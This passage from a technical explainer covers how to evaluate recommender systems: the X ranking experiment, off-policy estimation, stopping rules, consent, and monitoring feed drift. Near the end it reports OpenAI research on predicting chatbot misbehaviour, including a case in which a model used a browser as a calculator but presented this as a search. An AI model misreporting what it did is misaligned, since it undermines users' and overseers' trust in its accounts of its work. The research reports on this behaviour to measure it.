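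A holdout that begins after years of personalised ranking also can't show what users would be like if they had never had such ranking. A recent experiment on X suggests this limitation matters.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) studied active American users of X in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between its ranked "For you" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, and about three quarters of the participants were already using the ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so they could study the effects of turning the ranking on and of turning it off in one experiment. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

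The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people the researchers switched and people who kept their original feed:

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
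| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the "switched on" column is statistically significant, and none in the other column is. Because testing many outcomes makes false positives more likely, the researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. In only seven weeks, switching the ranking on moved this index slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

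Switching the ranking off moved the index by 0.02 in the same direction. The reported p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so the data rule out a reversal of 0.12. A lack of participants can't explain the missing reversal, since this half of the experiment had about three times as many people as the other half.

The researchers attribute the result to a change in whom people followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both the ranked and the chronological feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common. People who had the ranking switched on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, while those who had it switched off kept following the accounts they already followed.

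To check whether these choices could outlast the ranking, Gauthier and colleagues examined what participants would see in a chronological feed after the seven weeks. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the ranked feed than for those who had stayed, an increase of about 60%. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points, but it shows how the ranking could affect a feed that no longer uses it.

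The experiment doesn't prove that the accounts caused the asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and may have reacted differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not match them on others, such as a desire for control. A stronger test would switch the ranking on for a random group, then switch it off for a random half of that group and follow both halves.

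Most participants reported their own compliance, and 85% said they had stuck to the assigned feed always or most of the time. The effects seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small for a reliable comparison. X has changed its ranking greatly since 2023, so the study provides little evidence about the direction of any effect today. Celia Díaz Catalán, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), adds that nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade over a longer period.

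### Why Meta's experiments found no political effect

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, this substantially changed the political content users saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Other studies of Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, even though users saw many posts from like-minded sources.

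These results are largely compatible with the X experiment. Meta's users already had ranked feeds, so the researchers could measure only the effect of switching the ranking off. Switching it off on X had no detectable political effect either. The X experiment also found no change in party identification or affective polarisation, whichever way people switched. Other experiments on X did change affective polarisation, but they re-ranked hostile posts directly instead of comparing X's own two feeds.

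Each design answers a different question:

| Experiment | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Switch ranking off | The effect of removing it from people who are used to it | Effects that persist, for example through followed accounts |
| Switch ranking on | The effect of adding it for people who had avoided it | Different reactions among people who never avoided it |
| Leave the platform | The effect of the whole service | Which part of the service is responsible |

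Experiments of the last kind have found some political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation. Another, during the 2020 election, reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance.

Differences between platforms may also matter. Walter Quattrociocchi, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, considers the X and Meta findings complementary. He thinks X's ranking promoted whatever was engaging, which in that setting happened to be more conservative content. The same experiment could show a shift in another direction, or none, on a platform with different content.

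An operator can avoid part of the problem by randomly assigning new accounts to the two groups from their first day. Those users have not yet built a list of followed accounts under the production policy, so the two groups can develop separately. Comparing the groups still can't reveal effects that reach both, such as politicians adapting their posts to what the ranking promotes.

### Using the overlap between two policies

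Most updates are small, so the old and new policies would often show a user the same item. An ordinary A/B test compares the average outcomes of the two groups, so its result includes random variation in clicks on items that both policies would have shown.

Suppose the production policy shows item X 60% of the time and item Y 40%, while the new policy shows each half the time. Users click X 10% of the time and Y 15%. The new policy moves 10 displays in 100 from X to Y, so its gain is a tenth of the difference between the two click rates, or 0.5 percentage points. With 10,000 independent displays per group, an ordinary test has a standard error of about 0.46 points and can't reliably detect the gain. An evaluator can instead use all 20,000 displays to estimate the difference between the two items' click rates and take a tenth of it, which reduces the standard error to about 0.05 points.

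Off-policy estimators do the same for policies that choose among many items and adapt to each user. They give a display more weight when the two policies differ more in how likely they are to show that item. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2026) tested such estimators in a simulation with ten items and equal groups. The best estimator reduced variance by a factor of 19 when the policies were similar, 2.8 when they were less similar, and only 1.1 when they were very different.

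*Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) proves that a version of counterfactual estimation with a well-chosen baseline never has a higher variance than the ordinary comparison. It also extends the method to rankings, using the probability that users look at each result. In one simulation, the most precise split gave 81% of users the more exploratory policy and reduced the variance by 18% compared with equal groups. An operator concerned about safety should hesitate to expose that many users to an untested policy for such a modest gain. All the experiments are simulations, and Jeunen warns against taking the figures as predictions for real systems.

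These methods require the probability with which each policy chose each item. Sakhi and colleagues show that errors in estimating these probabilities can make the result worse than an ordinary comparison, although they propose more robust versions. The methods help little with outcomes that follow a long series of recommendations. If one policy always picks the same item and the other departs from it 5% of the time, the chance that they make the same 50 choices in a row is only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰). Sakhi and colleagues also assume that users don't affect one another. Users can affect one another through pooled training data, so an evaluator who pools it could estimate the wrong difference very precisely.

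### When an offline comparison makes fewer mistakes

*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the usual advice. In 10,000 simulated trials comparing policy A with a truly better policy B, an ordinary A/B test gave the wrong result 27.5% of the time. Inverse propensity scoring, applied only to an old log from policy A, gave the wrong result 9.1% of the time.

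The offline estimate of each policy was much noisier, but the errors tended to go in the same direction. If the users in the old log happened to click a lot, both estimates were too high and the ranking of the policies could still be right. In an A/B test, the users in one group may happen to click more and those in the other less. The variance of a difference between two estimates is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

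where the covariance measures how far the errors move together. Suppose each A/B estimate has a standard error of 1 and the errors are independent. The difference then has a standard error of 1.41. Offline, suppose each standard error is 3, but the errors have a correlation of 0.95. The standard error of the difference is then only 0.95. If B is truly better by 1 and the errors follow a bell curve, the A/B test picks the wrong policy 24% of the time and the offline comparison 15%.

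This advantage holds only if the log meets the usual requirements for off-policy estimation, so the method can't evaluate items that the old policy never showed. The two policies must also be similar enough for the errors to be positively correlated. In the trials behind the 27.5% and 9.1%, the similarity was 0.80 on a scale where 1 means that both policies favour high-reward items equally strongly. Offline comparison did better at most, but not all, of the similarity levels tested.

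The result mainly supports better analysis of A/B tests. Konishi and colleagues propose an estimator that uses a hypothetical "middle" policy between A and B. It uses A's data to compare A with the middle policy and B's data to compare the middle policy with B, so the errors within each comparison partly cancel. On logged data from a video service, it matched the error rate of existing methods with half as much A/B data. An operator could use this to end a test sooner or to expose fewer people to a policy that may be harmful.

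### Deciding in advance when to stop

An operator should fix its stopping rules before the test, because a team that has worked on a policy for months will be tempted to wait for one more week of data. For the video claim, the rules might look like this:

| What the operator observes | What it does |
|---|---|
| Exposure is more than 1.25 times the reference at any weekly check | Stops adding users and has reviewers check the sample |
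| The whole confidence interval is above 1.25 | Ends the test |
| More than 1% of users see over 30 weight-loss videos in a week | Returns those users to the reference policy and reviews the test |
| Average outcomes fall as the apparent winner gains users | Stops adding users and checks for symbiosis bias |

Checking results repeatedly during an experiment raises the chance of a false positive. If two policies are equally good and an evaluator tests for a difference at five equally spaced points, each time with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of finding a difference at least once is about 14%. The operator should therefore judge benefits only at the planned end, or require stronger evidence at each earlier check. It can accept more false alarms when checking for harms, since an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than continued exposure.

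The search engine needs a different rule because its harm is rare and serious. Suppose the pharmacists follow their offline check by grading a random sample of 2,000 searches during the live test. If the failure rate were at the limit of 1 in 1,000, they would find about two wrong answers on average. They would find eight or more in only about one sample in 1,000, so the operator could set eight as an automatic stop. A single answer that could kill somebody should trigger an immediate correction, whatever the count.

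The video claim covers twelve retrainings, so the operator should not shorten the test just because the early results are good. It can limit the number of people at risk by starting with 1% of users and adding more only after several retrainings, though on a service with 10 million users, 1% is still 100,000 people.

Ending the test doesn't undo all of its effects. Clicks from a harmful policy may remain in the production model's training data, so the operator needs to be able to find and exclude them. Returning users to the old policy also doesn't remove the accounts they started following during the test. If a policy can have such lasting effects, the operator should set a lower threshold for stopping the test and offer to show affected users which accounts they added during it.

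### Consent and risk to participants

Gauthier and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics committee and informed consent from every participant. They paid participants up to $10 and changed only a setting that any user of X could change. Even so, the change shifted some participants' political views and affected whom they followed. An ethics committee judging a similar study should not assume that a familiar setting is harmless or that its effects end with the study.

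Companies commonly run A/B tests without asking each user. That is reasonable for a test of a button's colour, but harder to defend for a test of whether a policy worsens eating disorders. For the second kind of test, the operator should ask for specific consent, explain what may change, and let people leave without losing access to the service. Someone outside the product team should also review the plan.

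Asking for consent makes the sample less representative, but the operator can still compare policies fairly among volunteers by recruiting them first and then assigning policies at random only to them.

An operator can learn how weight-loss videos affect people by showing a random group fewer of them, without deliberately showing anyone more. It should keep minors and people known to be vulnerable out of any group likely to see more. But if a test excludes minors, its results don't show that the policy is safe for them, and releasing it to them would be the first test of how it affects them.

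Individual consent also can't cover everyone affected by a test whose data is pooled with other users' data, because clicks from people who agreed to try a new policy can change the model that serves people who refused. The operator should therefore keep data from a risky test out of the production model until the test is over and someone has reviewed the results.

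## Monitoring for drift after release

When a test ends and the new policy goes to everyone, retraining continues and the feed keeps changing. Suppose weight-loss videos make up 4.0% of what users see at launch and 6.0% twelve weeks later. There are four possible causes:

- The world has changed. It may be January, when many people start diets.
- The mix of users has changed because some kinds of people have joined and others have left.
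- The retrained policy shows the topic more often.
- Users' own tastes have changed because of what the feed has shown them.

To separate these causes, the operator needs four things from the day of release. The production policy serves almost everyone, and a frozen reference policy serves a small random group. Both groups see a randomised slice, a few places in the feed that the operator fills at random from one common pool of videos. They also answer the same survey every few months.

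### Tracing a rise of two percentage points

After twelve weeks, weight-loss videos have risen from 4.0% of the feed to 6.0% under the production policy and 4.5% under the frozen one. Users were randomly assigned to the two policies, and both groups were measured over the same period, including January. Retraining therefore accounts for 1.5 points of the 2.0-point rise under the production policy, and the other 0.5 points would have occurred without it.

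To explain those 0.5 points, the operator reweights the frozen group to match the mix of users at launch. Suppose students made up 20% of users at launch and 24% twelve weeks later. In the frozen group, the topic now fills 8.3% of students' feeds and 3.3% of everyone else's. With the launch mix, the average would be 0.2 × 8.3% + 0.8 × 3.3%, or 4.3%. The new mix accounts for 0.2 points, and changes in the world account for about 0.3. Reweighting works only for characteristics that the operator records.

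A release can change the mix of users. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models a recommender whose users keep arriving and leaving. After the algorithm changes, the mix takes time to settle, and A/B results from that period are biased indicators of long-term performance.

The operator can also break down the 1.5 points without changing anyone's feed, by running the production model on the frozen group's requests and recording what it would have shown. If the topic's share comes to 5.6%, the model itself accounts for 1.1 points, because it had the same users and histories as the frozen policy. The remaining 0.4 points come from differences in history. Users of the production policy have watched more weight-loss videos, and the model responds to that.

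The randomised slice gives better evidence of a change in tastes than viewing histories or clicks in the ordinary feed, because both groups see videos from the same pool, in the same places and with the same probabilities. Suppose users of the production policy click the weight-loss videos there 13% of the time and users of the frozen policy 11%. That gap probably comes from a difference between the users, which points to a preference shift. Viewing histories don't prove a shift because people can only watch what the feed offers, and clicks in the ordinary feed don't prove one because a better model may pick more appealing weight-loss videos.

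People leaving the service could produce the same gap. Suppose 20 of every 100 users are keen on the topic and click 31% of such videos, while the other 80 click 6%, for an average of 11%. To raise the average to 13% without changing anyone's taste, about 29 of the 80 less interested users would have to leave. The operator would notice a loss on that scale in its retention figures, but a smaller loss could explain part of the gap. Comparing remaining users' clicks on the slice with their own clicks just after launch helps rule this out.

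Google used the same principle to find out whether people learn to ignore search ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes showing two groups different ads for several months, then treating both identically. Any later difference in clicks had to come from what users had learned. The team had found it "basically impossible" to extract such small effects from a running A/B test by modelling, because seasons and other updates could change the main effect by more than user learning did.

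To get results before the experiment ended, the experimenters also gave the new ads each day to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old ones, and compared this sample with people who had seen the new ads all along. In a personalised feed, the operator also has to randomise the items, because the same policy will show the two groups different items if their histories differ.

### How large each part has to be

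The number of showings needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates. For 13% and 11%, this gives about 4,100 independent showings per group. Half the gap would take roughly four times as many.

Showings to the same user are not independent, since someone who clicks one weight-loss video is more likely to click the next. If each user sees *m* showings and the correlation between one user's clicks is ρ, the operator multiplies *n* by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten showings per user and a correlation of 0.1, the operator needs about 7,900 showings.

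The slice can be small. Suppose users see 100 videos a day, the operator fills one place in 200 at random, and a tenth of those random places go to weight-loss videos. Each user then sees about 0.35 randomly placed weight-loss videos a week, so 11,700 users per group give 4,100 showings a week. If a random video gets half as many clicks as a chosen one, the slice reduces total clicks by 0.25%.

The size of the frozen group depends on the rarest outcome the operator wants to watch. If the topic's share of the feed varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a frozen group of about 3,100 users can detect a gap of 0.5 points in the average, provided the production group is much larger. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.25% in the proportion of users who see more than 30 weight-loss videos a week, the operator needs a frozen group of about 12,400. If minors are 5% of users,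 the same precision for minors requires a frozen group of about 250,000, or a smaller one that oversamples minors.

The survey is usually the limiting part. Suppose 30% of frozen-policy users and 33% of production-policy users say they want more videos about losing weight. Detecting that difference takes about 3,800 answers per group. If 5% of people respond, the operator must invite about 75,000 from each group, which is most of a frozen group of 100,000. A survey every three months is therefore more realistic than a weekly one. If the operator asks the same people again and their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the number needed by 36%, to about 2,400 per group.

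### How each part decays

The frozen policy was not trained on any videos that appeared after the freeze. If half of all viewing moves to new videos every four weeks, then after twelve weeks only an eighth of viewing goes to videos from before the freeze. A model that scores videos by their features handles new videos better than one that stores a separate entry for each video, but it still can't identify a new diet craze. As the frozen feed becomes duller, people may leave it, and the gap between the policies starts to reflect the frozen policy's age as well as the effects of retraining.

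The operator therefore has to replace the reference, perhaps every three months, while still measuring drift from the original level. It can run the old and new references side by side for a few weeks, on separate random groups, and multiply the ratio between them by any later change. If the new reference shows 1.15 times as much of the topic as the old one, and the production policy later shows 1.2 times as much as the new one, then exposure is 1.38 times the original level. Each ratio is under a limit of 1.25, but their product is over it. Errors also accumulate, so a chain of four ratios, each with an independent error of 3%, has an error of about 6%.

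A frozen model never trains on the other group's clicks, but those clicks can still affect its inputs. For example, the model may use the number of likes on a video, and nearly all of those likes come from the production policy's users. If 0.2 of the 0.5 points in the frozen group arose this way, retraining would account for 1.7 points of the rise, not 1.5. Counting likes separately for each group removes this link, though the frozen group's counts will be noisy. If creators make more weight-loss videos because the production policy promotes those videos, the operator cannot remove that effect.

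People can also move between groups. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, lists unstable cookies, survivorship bias and selection bias among the problems of long tests. If the operator assigns policies by browser cookie and 10% of people clear their cookies each month, nearly all of those who leave the frozen group end up in the production group, and people with a history on the production policy replace them. After three months, only 73% of the frozen group has been there from the start, and a true taste gap of 2 points is measured as about 1.5. Assigning policies by account avoids most of this switching.

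The randomised slice needs fresh videos every week, chosen without the production policy's retrieval model so that the pool doesn't drift with the policy. Using only videos from the last few hours makes it unlikely that one group of users has already seen more of them than another. A random video may also get fewer clicks next to excellent videos than in a dull feed. Placing it at the start of a session reduces this effect.

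Survey panels shrink over time. If 80% of respondents answer again in each round, 41% remain after four further rounds, so an operator that needs 2,400 respondents at the end must start with about 5,900. The people who stop answering may be the unhappiest, which would bias the results. The operator can detect part of this bias by comparing their first answers with those of the people who stayed, and can check the panel against a fresh random sample in each round.

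### Five measures of drift

The simplest measure is exposure share. Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, define an item's exposure as the probability that the user looks at it. On that definition, a topic's share is

exposure share = (sum of looking probabilities for the topic's items) / (sum for all items)

A result's share of exposure depends on its position as well as how often it is displayed. In the two-result search example, everyone looks at rank 1 and half look at rank 2, so a result gets 67% of the exposure at rank 1 and 33% at rank 2, even though it makes up half of the displays in both cases.

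Concentration describes how unevenly exposure falls on creators or items. For *n* creators with exposures *x*, the Gini coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 × n² × average x)

If four creators have 10, 20, 30 and 40 views, the Gini coefficient G is 0.25. If they have 5, 10, 15 and 70, it is 0.5. The calculation should include creators with no views. It also has to use the same number of displays from each group, because a group with fewer displays leaves more of the catalogue unseen and so appears more concentrated.

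Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, measured concentration in real feeds, using Twitter data that Milli and colleagues collected in February 2023. Their index was a different one, network centralisation, and it was 0.24 in the chronological feed and 0.46 in the ranked one. Elon Musk's account reached 94 of 376 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. The data cover about two weeks, so they show a difference between the two feeds but not a trend over time.

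Divergence from the reference covers all topics at once. Write Pₖ for topic *k*'s share under the production policy and Fₖ for its share under the frozen one:

divergence = ½ × Σₖ |Pₖ − Fₖ|

The divergence between the production and reference topic mixes is the fraction of the feed that would have to change topic to make them equal. If weight loss gains 1.5 percentage points and other topics lose a total of 1.5, the divergence is 1.5%. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, but it is harder to interpret and becomes infinite if the production policy shows a topic that the reference never does. Chance makes either measure positive even when two policies are identical, so the operator should split the frozen group in half and measure the divergence between the halves.

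An average over all users can stay constant while each person's feed narrows. Calibration compares each user's feed with that user's past interests:

calibration gap = average over users of ½ × Σₖ |topic's share of the feed − topic's share of past choices|

If a user's past choices were 70% cooking and 30% travel, and their feed is 95% cooking and 5% travel, the gap between the two is 0.25. The past choices have to predate the release. Otherwise the history narrows along with the feed, and the gap can stay near zero while travel disappears.

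The last measure is the gap between user groups:

group gap = (production − frozen, for minors) − (production − frozen, for adults)

Suppose the topic's share for minors is 9.0% under the production policy and 5.0% under the frozen one, while for adults it is 5.8% under the production policy and 4.5% under the frozen one. Retraining has added 4.0 points for minors and 1.3 for adults, a gap of 2.7 points. If minors are 5% of users, the overall shares are about 6.0% and 4.5%, close to those for adults.

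Monitoring should also include a separate comparison of exposure across groups of creators. Morik and colleagues divide each group's average exposure by its merit, the proportion of users who would want its items, and track the difference between groups over time. In their example, 51% of readers want right-leaning articles and 49% want left-leaning ones. Sorting by popularity gives the right-leaning articles all of the top ten places. A tiny change in demand could give those places to the left-leaning articles instead, so a large jump in exposure doesn't imply a large change in what readers want.

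A gap between groups of creators is also not enough to identify its cause. Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from Twitter's ranking than others did, but this advantage disappeared when they controlled for attention from Musk, verification status and posting style.

### Alarm limits and slow drift

Before release, an operator should set a harm limit, which it must not exceed whatever the cause, and a lower alarm limit that triggers an investigation. In the example, the ratio of production to frozen exposure is 6.0 / 4.5, or 1.33. If both groups watch the same number of videos, this ratio exceeds the limit of 1.25 in the video claim.

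An operator that checks 20 topics every week makes 1,040 comparisons a year. At the 5% level, about 52 of them would look significant even if nothing had drifted. A threshold of about 0.1%, or a gap of 3.3 standard errors, would reduce this to roughly one false alarm a year.

Comparing each week only with the previous one misses slow drift, just as comparing each release only with its predecessor does. Suppose the gap between the two policies grows by 0.125 points a week, and each weekly measurement has an independent standard error of 0.1. The change from one week to the next then has a standard error of 0.14, so a rise of 0.125 is hard to distinguish from noise. After twelve such rises, the gap is 1.5 points. If the operator instead tests the whole gap every week, the gap will typically pass the threshold of 0.33 points in the third week.

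A gap can also stop growing before it reaches the threshold. To detect a small but persistent one, the operator can keep a running total, known as a cumulative sum:

total this week = the larger of 0 and (total last week + this week's gap − 0.1)

After the weekly subtraction, a steady gap of 0.2 points adds an average of 0.1 a week to the total, which reaches an alarm level of 0.5 after about five weeks. With no gap, the subtraction pulls the total back towards zero. But random groups differ by chance, and if the frozen group saw 0.2 points less of the topic from the start, the total would reach the alarm level without any drift. To prevent this, the operator should measure the gap before release, while both groups have the same policy, and subtract it from later gaps.

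Some changes seen just after a release fade within weeks. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users per group, in which one group saw a special page about new features after an update. Page views fell by 3.1% in the first week, but the effect was no longer significant by the end of the third. An operator that acted on the first week's data would have withdrawn a harmless feature. If the possible harm is serious, early withdrawal may still be the right decision, because waiting three weeks would expose people to it.

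Other changes keep growing. Hohnhold and colleagues tracked users' willingness to click ads after ten changes to Google's system, and each time it approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If tastes in the video feed followed such a curve and had moved 63% of the way to their new level after twelve weeks, the slice's 2-point gap would eventually reach about 3.2 points. Tastes for videos may not behave like attitudes to ads, so the operator should treat this forecast as a reason to keep measuring.

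An operator can look for the feedback loop before exposure has moved at all. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose adding a little random noise to a model's predictions and checking whether the next period's predictions move with it. The noise is unrelated to everything else, so it can influence later predictions only through a feedback loop. If raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by β units, the standard error of the estimated β is about

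(natural variation in tomorrow's prediction) / (size of the noise × √n)

With a natural variation of 1, noise of 0.1 and 100,000 independent examples, the standard error is about 0.03, so the operator could usually detect a β of 0.09. The researchers wanted an early warning because engineers were about to connect a search engine's classifier to other predictive systems. Their pilot added artificial feedback to historical logs, so it did not show whether the live classifier had any feedback.

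### When drift is legitimate learning

A policy that starts showing baby videos to new parents has drifted, and it has done its job. The slice and the survey help to distinguish this from a problem. If retraining has increased a topic's exposure, the likely explanations are:

| Clicks on identical random results | Survey answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both groups | Users want the topic | The policy has found an existing interest |
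| Same in both groups | Users want less of it | The policy is pursuing clicks that users regret |
| Higher under the production policy | Users want the topic | Tastes have shifted, and the harm depends on the topic |
| Higher under the production policy | Users want less of it | Viewing may have become compulsive |

A large experiment in China shows how hard the judgement can be. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform boosted short videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. It boosted them only between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users, and stopped once a user had received one reminder. In a sample of 200,000 people, 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

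Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use by 2.18%. The increase persisted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest. The reminders revealed this interest, and the recommender then showed these users more celebrity content. If so, the policy corrected the recommender's mistake about existing tastes. But the reminders may instead have given some people a new taste for celebrities. Showing both groups identical random videos after the campaign would help separate the two explanations.

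Even if Luo and colleagues are right, people who should have been asleep spent longer on the app. A system can match people to videos better and still harm them more, so the drift may be unacceptable even if tastes haven't changed. If the operator had set a limit on late-night use, this drift would count against that limit however much people enjoyed the videos.

More activity is also a poor sign that a search engine is helping its users. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* points out that worse results make people search more in the short term, because they have to try again, but later they abandon the search engine.

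One way to recognise legitimate learning is to look for interest that arose outside the feed. *Feedback Loop Intensity Monitoring and Automatic Intervention*, an anonymous public design, scores how strongly the feedback loop operates on a topic. It lowers the score if the user also searches for the topic, goes to it directly or follows its creators. As the adjusted score passes successive thresholds, the system offers more alternatives, then caps the topic's share in proportion, and finally imposes a hard cap and adds exploratory items.

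The discount is sensible for a new parent who searches for advice about babies. It is riskier when people follow accounts because the feed promoted them, as happened in the experiment that switched on X's ranking. Those follows would then be used to discount the feed's own influence. Counting only searches and follows from before the release avoids this problem, but it treats every new interest as possibly caused by the feed.

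Carroll and colleagues recommend investigating a policy that departs far from their list of safe shifts, but they do not treat the departure as proof of harm. Operators can reasonably treat a drift alarm the same way. For most topics, an operator can accept a shift if users say they want it and it is not close to a harm limit. For weight-loss videos shown to people with eating disorders, a stated wish for more may be part of the illness, so the exposure limit should apply regardless of what users say in surveys.

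### What operators have made public

Companies have published parts of this design, and Google's account of its ad studies is the most complete. Google found strong long-term effects on smartphones, so it cut the number of search ads there by about half over two years. The studies usually took about three months each.

Spotify's *holdout group*, a page from its experimentation platform, gives another reason to keep a long-term holdout: separate A/B tests miss interactions between features released at different times. But without identical random results, a holdout can't show whether users' tastes have changed.

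There is much less evidence on drift alarms. There is no public evidence that any company uses the anonymous design. In *Algorithmic Drift*, Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures of how far a recommender changes users' leanings, including whether people move towards harmful content, but tested them only on simulated users. No large platform appears to have published its alarm limits for exposure drift or the share of traffic it randomises to detect that drift. Nor does any appear to have published a preference shift measured on identical results in a personalised feed.

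*Better Feeds* (2025), from an expert group at Georgetown University's KGI, proposes that platforms publish the measures they use for long-term user value and for judging the teams that design recommenders. An outside evaluator would also need to know when the operator froze the reference policy, how many people still use it, and how it fills the random places. Without those details, nobody outside the company could tell whether a reported gap of 1.5 points came from retraining or from an outdated reference policy.

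## Deciding to release, hold or roll back

When an operator is deciding on a release, some results may favor it and others count against it without contradicting each other, because the evaluations measure different things. Suppose the off-policy estimate for a new video policy shows 2% more clicks, and the A/B test shows more viewing time. But simulated exposure to weight-loss videos exceeds the limit under one of three user models, and two reviewers who scrolled through sample feeds found them grim. The estimate and the A/B test measured engagement, the simulation measured exposure after twelve retrainings, and the reviewers judged the videos themselves. A policy can increase both viewing time and harm, sometimes for the same reason.

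The operator should judge each claim about harm separately, using only evidence that could have revealed that harm. If it combined everything into one score, a gain in viewing time could cancel out a breach of a limit.

| Evidence | Can detect | Misses | Cost | Risk to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Wrong or dangerous items, including ones no user has seen | What users want, and the effects of repetition | High for each item graded | None |
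| Off-policy estimation | Changes in clicks or complaints on items the old policy sometimes showed | New items, rare harms and later retrainings | Low once the system logs probabilities | Only from the randomness in the log |
| Simulation | Drift that builds up over many retrainings | Any reaction that the user model leaves out | Weeks of engineering, then little per run | None |
| A/B test | Real users' reactions, on whatever the operator measures | Slow effects, rare harms and effects that reach both groups | Weeks of traffic and separate training data | Limited to the test group, unless the groups share training data |
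| Long-term monitoring | Drift, changed tastes and delayed losses | Harms common to both policies, and anything nobody measures | A frozen policy, random places and regular surveys | Highest, because nearly everyone has the policy |

### How well offline tests have predicted live behaviour

Companies rarely publish an offline forecast together with the live result, but OpenAI has done so for ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled user messages from past conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers applied the same grading to real conversations.

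When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right 54% of the time on the same categories. A set of difficult prompts can be good at finding failures but predict poorly how common they will be.

The replays did less well against the simple assumption that nothing would change. For the model GPT-5.4, they beat it in only 11 of 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate had changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the live results, but they had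 updated the method after the model's release and were testing their own company's method. The method is also unsuitable for behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

A recommender's operator can use only part of this method. A grader can judge a chatbot's reply by reading it, even if no user has seen a similar one. The operator can likewise run logged requests through a new policy and count the weight-loss videos it would show. But that count applies only to the first day, because the policy then retrains on users' clicks.

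Offline and live results can also disagree about the same harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report for a chat model released in March, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on offline self-harm tests. An online experiment showed no increase in undesirable replies, so OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the disparity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) repeated the promise two months later. It also reports that the share of acceptable replies on the standard self-harm test fell from 93.6% for GPT-5.3's predecessor to 88.4% for GPT-5.3 and was 87.8% for GPT-5.5.

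Both results may be right, because the offline prompts are deliberately difficult. But neither card gives the number of live replies that OpenAI checked. If 3 replies in 100,000 are harmful and a new model doubles that rate, an operator must check about 785,000 random replies per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If all the harmful replies occur in conversations about self-harm, and these make up 1 in 1,000 conversations, the rates within them are 3% and 6%, and about 750 graded replies per group are enough. The operator must search about 750,000 conversations per group to find those replies, but a classifier can do most of the searching.

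### Results that should block a release alone

The operator should choose in advance which results will block a release even if all the others are good, just as it sets the stopping rules before a live test. A bad result should count for more than a clean one, because a clean result may only mean that the check could not detect the harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

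For the video feed and the search engine, any one of these results should be enough:

- Pharmacists find a dose that could kill someone, or more wrong doses than the limit allows. The operator fixes the fault before users see the new results.
- The whole interval of an off-policy estimate of complaints is above the limit. The operator doesn't start a live test.
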